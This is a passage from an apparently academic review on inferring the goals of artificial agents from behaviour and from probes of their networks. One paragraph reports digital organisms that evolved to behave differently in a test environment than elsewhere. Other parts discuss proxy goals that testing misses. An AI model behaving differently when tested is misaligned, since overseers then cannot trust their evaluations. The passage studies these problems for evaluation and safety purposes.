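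Neither study shows how often the observers were wrong, because the researchers didn't know the agents' goals. One person thought that the agent on the ice wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible". Hilpert and colleagues point out that the reward function didn't include safety, but the remark may still be right. A fall ends the attempt, so an agent rewarded only for reaching the exit also has reason to learn to avoid holes.

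### Morgan's canon

The best-known rule against reading too much into behaviour comes from the British scientist Conwy Lloyd Morgan. *Morgan's Canon* (Halina, 2026) explains that he proposed in 1894 that researchers should not attribute an action to a "higher" mental faculty if a "lower" one could explain it. Morgan's dog could open a gate by lifting the latch with his head. He had first lifted it by accident and then learned to repeat the movement, although it looked as if he understood latches.

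Morgan warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth", though many researchers take his canon to mean that the simplest explanation is the best. Which explanation is simplest also depends on what one counts. The hypothesis that chimpanzees reason about causes as humans do adds a process to the account of their minds, but it may require fewer evolutionary changes, because the two species are close relatives. Halina suggests using the canon case by case, where there is independent evidence that the species has the simpler ability.

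That version suits artificial agents fairly well. Arguments about shared ancestry don't apply to them, but testers often know what an agent's network can and can't do. An agent with no memory, for example, can't be returning to where it remembers seeing the cheese. A general preference for simplicity is less useful, since "the mouse wants nothing" is about as simple as an explanation can be, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed.

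A tester who always assumes habit until someone proves otherwise will also miss some real goals. Andrews (2020) argues that scientific rules meant to prevent bias about animals introduce biases of their own. How much evidence to demand depends partly on how much harm each mistake would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar proposal for animal welfare, where wrongly denying that an animal can suffer may do more harm than wrongly accepting it. A company about to put a robot among people should worry more about missing a proxy goal than about suspecting one that isn't there, since a false suspicion would lead only to some extra testing. A scientist who wants to know whether a network can have goals at all has less reason to err on the side of suspecting them.

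### Tests that don't suit the subject

Dogs once seemed to lack object permanence, the ability to keep track of things that are out of sight. Experimenters put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward. Voudouris and colleagues explain that the container distracted the dogs, so they kept track of it instead of the reward. Later experiments with other measures suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

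Their example from computers is arithmetic. A language model receives text in chunks called tokens. A common number such as 100 may be a single token rather than three separate digits, which makes it hard for the model to line up the digits of a long sum. When researchers reduced this problem, the models did much better.

Agents without language have similar problems with their sensors. Suppose a robot's camera has a 60-degree field of view and an image 64 pixels wide, so each pixel covers about one degree. A ball 5 centimetres across fills less than one pixel once it is about 3 metres away. A tester standing beside the robot can still see the ball and, if the robot ignores it, might conclude that the robot doesn't want it.

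Limits in memory or training can also lead a tester to mistake inability for lack of motivation. An agent without memory will fail any test with hidden food, and an agent that has never encountered a door may treat it as a wall. Before blaming a failure on motivation, the tester should check each ability separately. If the task involves hidden food, the tester should first check that the agent can reach visible food in the same place, then use another task to check that it can remember a location for as long as the test requires. Rearing subjects in the same surroundings, as in the experiment with chicks and machines, removes differences in experience but leaves differences in eyes and bodies.

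### What the errors show

A success can be as hard to interpret as a failure. In one experiment, two people gave dogs hints about where food was hidden, but only one of them had seen where it went. Dogs followed that person's hint about 65 to 75 per cent of the time, and some researchers took this as a sign that dogs have a simple understanding of what others know. But Abdai and Miklósi (2022), in *After 150 years of watching*, note that people who did the same task described at least three ways of solving it. Some thought about what the person giving the hint knew, some worked out what that person could see, and others used cues such as a turned head.

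Many different processes can produce the same behaviour. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues call this a many-to-one problem in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences* (2022). They recommend signature testing, which looks for characteristic errors and biases instead of concentrating on how often the subject succeeds. In *Animal Minds* (2024), Halina supports the method but thinks researchers should also make more use of neuroscience and biology.

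In *Inherently Analog Quantity Representations in Olive Baboons (Papio anubis)*, baboons chose between two cups of food, and their accuracy depended on the ratio between the amounts. The experimenters knew exactly how much was in each cup. If the baboons had been reading the experimenters' unintended cues, as Hans did, they should have done equally well whatever the ratio. Their mistakes look more like those of an animal that estimates amounts for itself.

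The same approach could separate motives in an artificial agent. Suppose a robot learned to fetch a red cup that was always at the left end of a shelf during training. Its goal could be any of at least three things: the cup, which it recognises by the handle; whatever is at the left end; or the nearest red thing. The table shows how often a robot with each goal would fetch the cup in 100 trials of each kind, if it made no other mistakes.

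| Trial | Wants the cup | Wants what is at the left end | Wants the nearest red thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cup at the right end | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Red bowl nearer than the cup | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Handle turned away | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 300 | 300 | 300 |

All three robots succeed 75 per cent of the time, but we can tell them apart by the kind of trial in which each fails and by what it does when it fails. The second robot would reach for the empty left end, and the third would bring the bowl. The first would probably search or stop, which suggests that it has trouble recognising the cup rather than that it wants something else.

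Real robots would produce messier numbers, and a tester would have to calculate how probable the whole pattern is under each candidate. De Cothi and colleagues did something similar when they compared the individual moves of rats and people with those of simulated learners. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2025), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, also want researchers to infer an agent's decision strategy from its sequence of actions and to build environments that isolate differences in behaviour.

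In *Old ideas, new twist*, Razavi doubts that signature testing can overcome the stronger version of the many-to-one problem. That seems fair, because someone can always describe a fixed rule that makes the same mistakes as a robot that wants red things. But the method can still show that the robot is following redness and not the cup, which is what its owner most needs to know.

### When the test differs from use

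Even a correct result may apply only to the conditions of the test. Many robots learn in simulation, where every red cup might be exactly the same shade. A robot that had learned to seek that shade would find the cup wherever a tester put it in the simulation, but would ignore a real cup of a different shade. It might also fail in a real kitchen because its joints are stiffer than the simulated ones. To find out which difference caused the failure, a tester can add them to the simulation one at a time, starting with the colours.

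If a robot keeps learning after its test, the result describes an earlier version of it. Brown and Young's maze agents changed their preferences when they trained on a second target, and a robot could do the same in somebody's home. A test can also mislead if the tester lets the robot learn during it but the owner later freezes the robot's weights, because the test may show a flexibility that the robot no longer has.

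Trials can also be too short. Shah and colleagues' apple-gathering agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, but a tester who ran it for only 25 steps, as in training, would not have discovered this.

Rare conditions are harder to deal with. Suppose a robot pursues a proxy goal only in a situation that comes up once in 10,000 tasks. The probability that n random trials will all miss it is

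(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ,

which is about 90 per cent for 1,000 trials. The tester would need about 30,000 trials for a 95 per cent chance of meeting the situation even once. A thousand robots doing 100 tasks a day each would meet it about ten times a day. And this assumes that the test includes the situation as often as ordinary use does. If it never appears in the test, extra trials don't help. Searching deliberately for levels where the agent does badly, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did in training, is more efficient, but it covers only the kinds of level that the search can generate.

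An agent can also come to behave differently because it is being tested. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Joel Lehman and colleagues, describes digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. The experimenter used a separate test environment to decide which ones to remove, and organisms evolved that behaved differently there than elsewhere. They had no language or intention to deceive, but some mutants happened to respond to features of the test environment in a way that kept them from being removed, so they multiplied.

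The same could happen to robots if their developers kept retraining or discarding those that failed a particular test. After enough rounds, passing might show only that the robot does the right thing in that test. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some tests out of the selection process and making test conditions hard to distinguish from ordinary use.

### What artificial subjects allow

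Testers of artificial agents also have some advantages over psychologists. They can copy an agent exactly, start two copies from the same state with the same random numbers, and move the coin for only one of them. In a simulator with no other source of chance, any difference between their paths must come from moving the coin. Nobody can do this with two mice, or even with one mouse tested twice, because the first test changes the mouse.

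Resetting an agent solves a related problem, which is that an infant can see a particular impossible event for the first time only once. If the tester restores an artificial agent's weights and memory after each trial, it can see the event for the first time thousands of times. Large numbers of trials also make small effects visible. With 50,000 levels, as in the rerun of CoinRun, chance will rarely shift a success rate of 59 per cent by more than half a percentage point, whereas with 100 levels it could easily shift it by 5 points. But all those trials test only one agent, and Pak and colleagues found that agents with the same training can differ widely. To learn about a training method, the tester has to train many agents.

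Researchers can retrain an agent with one part of its history changed and see what happens to its goal, whereas an animal has only one upbringing. Langosco and colleagues did this by moving the coin in 2 per cent of the training levels, and McGraw and colleagues by weakening the curiosity reward of their artificial fish. However, the retrained agent is a new individual, so the comparison is sound only if the researchers train several agents each way.

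The most useful advantage may be that a tester can try the test on agents whose goals are already known. Suppose a programmer programs 100 simulated mice to seek cheese and 100 to seek the corner, and a test classifies 95 of the first group and 10 of the second as cheese-seekers. A "cheese" result will then be right about 90 per cent of the time if half the agents tested later seek cheese, but only about 51 per cent of the time if one in ten does.

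These error rates may not carry over to trained networks, which are likely to behave less neatly than hand-written programs. The tester could train mice with the cheese in random places, so that going to the corner no longer earns full reward. Those mice would be more like the agents the test is meant for, but the tester would be less certain of their goals, because training can go wrong in unforeseen ways.

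## What does looking inside the agent add?

A tester with a copy of an artificial agent can record every number its network computes, whereas nobody can record all the activity in a real mouse's brain. The recordings could help distinguish a mouse agent that works out routes to the cheese from one that has a stored reaction to each maze, even if the two always make the same moves.

### Reading a network and changing it

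A network processes an image in stages called layers. Each layer computes numbers, called activations, from the activations of the previous layer. In game-playing networks, a layer's activations usually form several grids, called channels, and each position in a grid corresponds to a region of the image.

Probing means predicting some quantity from the activations. To find out whether a network registers which side the cheese is on, a researcher records its activations in many mazes, labels each recording "left" or "right", and trains a small program to predict the label. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each label k a score,

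score(k) = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃ + …,

and picks the label with the highest score. The g's are the activations, and the w's are weights that the probe learns for that label. If the probe also succeeds in new mazes, the activations contain the information.

Intervention means changing the activations while the network is running, letting the later layers finish their work, and seeing whether the agent acts differently.

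Only an intervention can show that the agent uses the information a probe finds. Suppose two activations are both 1 when the cheese is on the left and 0 when it is on the right, but the later layers respond only to the second. A probe that reads the first will locate the cheese every time. If the researcher sets the first to 0 while the cheese is on the left, the mouse will still go left, but setting the second to 0 will send it right. A probe can also succeed by detecting something other than its target. On CoinRun's training levels, a probe for the coin could work by detecting the wall beside it.

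### Cheese or corner?

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a mouse agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. The researchers put it elsewhere in about 5,000 new mazes where the paths to the cheese and the top right corner split at some point. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, and in many of the others it went towards the corner.

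The agent's choices were partly predictable. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4 per cent of the time, while a formula using three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close to the fork in a straight line, even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps to it. If the agent were only weighing the cheese against the walk, straight-line distance should make no difference once the steps were accounted for. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. That fits the evidence better than a single fixed goal does, though the formula still got nearly a fifth of the mazes wrong.

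The researchers then examined a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 in all. By eye, they found 11 channels whose high values followed the cheese around the maze. To test whether these channels mattered, they replaced the channels' activations with ones recorded in another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent's choice mainly through the position of the cheese, but they also carry other information that has a small effect.

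When Mini and colleagues set the activation at a single position in one of these channels to a high value, the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This did not work everywhere, and it worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top right. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must also detect cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

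We learn more from these edits about what the agent perceives than about what it wants. A false signal in a cheese channel is like a false smell of cheese, and the mouse's response shows that it uses the signal to decide where to go. Any wanting lies in what the later layers do with the signal. Mini and colleagues came closer to changing the goal with a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top right corner worked only when added. We would expect a vector that controlled the strength of a desire to work both when added and when subtracted.

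### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

It is easier to tell that an agent is acting for the sake of an outcome if it plans how to reach that outcome. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent's training was model-free, and it had no built-in world model or planning procedure. Its network has a memory and goes through its layers three times before each move.

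The researchers guessed that a plan would consist of facts about individual squares. For each square, they trained one probe to predict from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and another to predict in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe's only input was the 32 activations for that square in one layer, so it had just 160 weights and could do little of the puzzle-solving itself. As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the picture of the board, and it did far worse. The network had therefore already computed something about its future moves that such a simple probe could not easily get from the picture alone.

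Together, the predictions for all the squares formed paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when a route turned out to be blocked. The predictions became more accurate while the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move.

To test whether the agent followed these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded only if the agent took the long route and still solved the puzzle. The table gives the success rates in 200 levels of each type, both for these edits and for edits of similar size that used random weights.

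| Layer edited | Agent's own route | Same, random weights | Route of a box | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits are an important control because disturbing the network is sometimes enough to send the agent the long way round. The informed edits worked much more often in every case. These edits resemble a detour task inside the network, since the agent gave up one route and used another to reach the same result. They also work on an agent whose weights are frozen, while the ordinary devaluation test may not.

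This is better evidence that an agent acts for an outcome than behaviour could give, because the targets help determine the plan, and the plan helps determine the moves. It also counts against the idea that the agent merely has a stored reaction to each board. But Bush and colleagues assumed that the agent was trying to get boxes onto targets and investigated how it did so.

### A preference for short routes without a cost for steps

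In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plans of another Sokoban agent of the same design without probes. Of its 96 channels, 59 represented the future paths of the boxes or the agent. When the researchers erased what these channels had stored from the previous step, the share of puzzles the agent solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference.

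The interventions by Taufeeque and colleagues also show how a probe can mislead. When they edited the channels for the agent's own movement, the agent made the alternative move they had chosen 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent when they based the edits on a probe. They explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that merely varied along with the plan. For box movements the gap was small, 86.3 against 82.5 per cent.

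Following the connections between channels revealed much of the planning procedure. Some connections extend paths one square at a time, from both the boxes and the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

The agent's preference for short routes comes from this procedure. The agent usually takes the shorter path because that path connects a box to a target first. The values in the path channels do not fall as a path gets longer. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Training had taken away 0.1 points for every step, and an observer computing a reward function from the agent's moves would probably have included a penalty for steps, which these channels do not represent.

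### Mistakes that look like a lack of motivation

Bennett's problem is that we have to infer an agent's wants and beliefs from the same behaviour. A probe can ease this problem by supplying separate evidence about the agent's beliefs, in the limited sense of how its network represents its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used probes this way in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Their agent was a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, which received each grid as text, with instructions to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible.

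The model chose the best available move 97.3 per cent of the time in grids of 7 by 7 squares, but only 78.7 per cent of the time in grids of 15 by 15. These figures alone don't show whether the model was pursuing the goal less consistently in large grids or was just worse at working out the best move.

Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to predict what was on each square from the model's activations before the model began to reason in words. The probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly and was poor at finding walls, but on average it placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions. The researchers then computed the best move on the probe's map and compared it with the model's actual move.

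If the goal is three squares to the right and the agent steps up, it has made a mistake on the real grid. But if the decoded map puts the goal directly above the agent, the step is a sensible way to pursue the goal given a false belief about where it is. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded map. The share ranged from 37.4 per cent in the grids with the most walls to 88.4 per cent in grids with few. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the apparent failures came from inaccurate representations rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

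I would be wrong to treat the decoded maps as the model's full beliefs.

Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 61 to 87 per cent were right on the real grid, depending on grid size. The model must often have used information that the probe missed. A wrong map can also make a wrong move look right by chance, especially in an open grid, where two of the four moves usually lead closer to the goal. Comparing the decoded maps with maps containing random errors of the same size would show how often this happens.

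The interventions were also less successful than those in Sokoban. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Doing this one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 trials. Replacing the activations for the grid's text in every layer did change the move, but that is close to showing the model a different grid. The maps therefore reveal information in the network, but the study does not establish that this information caused the mistakes.

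The method also works for agents without language, because a probe needs only activations and a record of where things were. If a mouse agent walks to an empty square, a decoded map might show that its network still represents cheese there. However, Arghal and colleagues knew the model's goal because they had put it in the instructions. With a mouse agent, the tester would have to compute the best moves on the decoded map for each candidate goal, such as the cheese and the corner, and see which better matched the agent's actual moves.

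Some of the model's behaviour may depend on its training on text. It picked up a useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its inefficient moves in that test were towards the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An agent trained only in mazes without keys could not have learned this.

### Reading the value function

If an agent has a value function, a tester can show it different scenes and read off its estimates of future reward. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and colleagues did this with a CoinRun agent they had trained. The coin was the only source of reward, so the estimate was roughly the probability of finishing the level. They also used attribution, which divides the estimate among the features the network detects in the picture. Coins generally raised the estimate, while enemies and buzzsaws lowered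 it.

This sometimes revealed errors that were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour. At one point, the estimate jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another, it fell from 94 to 85 per cent because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw.

To check their reading of the network, Hilton and colleagues edited its weights to make it blind to buzzsaws. After the edit, the agent failed 12.76 per cent of levels by hitting a buzzsaw, up from 0.37 per cent, while its other failures hardly changed. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed 32.20 per cent of levels by hitting one, so the edited network could still detect many buzzsaws in some other way.

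A high value doesn't show that the agent wants the thing in view. An agent that gets reward only for opening chests should assign a high value to holding a key, because it can use the key to open a chest. An agent should also assign a low value to a coin behind an obstacle it can't pass, even if the coin would bring a large reward. The value function may also have learned a different proxy from the policy, as happened in Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent.

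An agent's estimate of future reward may even respond to something that isn't an object. When Hilton and colleagues trained an agent on only 100 levels, its estimate rose smoothly during each level, apparently because it had memorised how long was left. Two researchers judged, on average, about 20 per cent of that network's features to be interpretable, compared with 84 per cent for networks trained on 100,000 levels. These figures are only a rough guide because the researchers had some clues about which network they were judging.

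The agent's value estimates also have no natural unit. Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a value such as 4.3 means nothing by itself, since values, like rewards, can be rescaled without changing the agent's preferences. A tester can learn something by comparing one agent's estimates for cheese and for an empty corner, but not by comparing two agents' estimates for cheese.

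Some goals can't be expressed as ordinary rewards. Suppose a robot passes two junctions on every trip, and its goal is to turn the same way at both. Let a left turn earn a points at the first junction and c at the second, and a right turn earn b and d. Turning the same way twice earns a + c or b + d, and turning different ways earns a + d or b + c. Both pairs have the same total, so the two acceptable trips can't both earn more than the two unacceptable ones. Abel and Ho describe a proof that every finite environment of the standard kind has some set of acceptable policies that no reward based only on the current situation can pick out. A robot could learn to turn the same way twice by copying people, and a tester looking for the value of each turn would miss the goal.

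### What a search inside the network can miss

A probe can detect only what its labels describe. One trained to locate cheese will not reveal that the agent is heading for the corner. A probe can also miss information that is present because the probe is too simple. In the language model, a linear probe identified only 39.1 per cent of squares, while a more flexible one identified 75.7 per cent in the same grids. But a very flexible probe may compute the answer itself from information the network never uses.

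A goal may also be spread across the network. Mini and colleagues found channels that tracked the cheese, but the agent's tendency to head for the corner could come from many weights that each slightly favour going up or right. In that case, no single activation would represent the corner, and a tester who found none could not conclude that the agent was indifferent to it. Even in the Sokoban agent, whose planning researchers understand unusually well, Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

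It is also unclear how far these findings extend to other agents. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in four more Sokoban networks, but all had the same design. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* examines an agent that must collect three keys in order before it can reach a gem. The paper describes replication in other environments and with other kinds of network as the most important next step.

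Somebody still has to propose what to look for, though AI systems can now do some of this. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it formed plans. The team had no access to the web or to Bush and colleagues' results, but on average it recovered 75.8 per cent of 11 findings from that original study. The published paper may have been in the models' training data, but other research systems using the same models recovered at most 19.2 per cent, so memory alone is unlikely to explain the result. Those systems often chose unsuitable quantities to probe for early on, which held back all their later work. The team of agents was good at finding representations of future moves but had more trouble designing interventions to show that the Sokoban agent used them. It also did not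 discover that the Sokoban agent plans backwards from the targets as well as forwards from the boxes.
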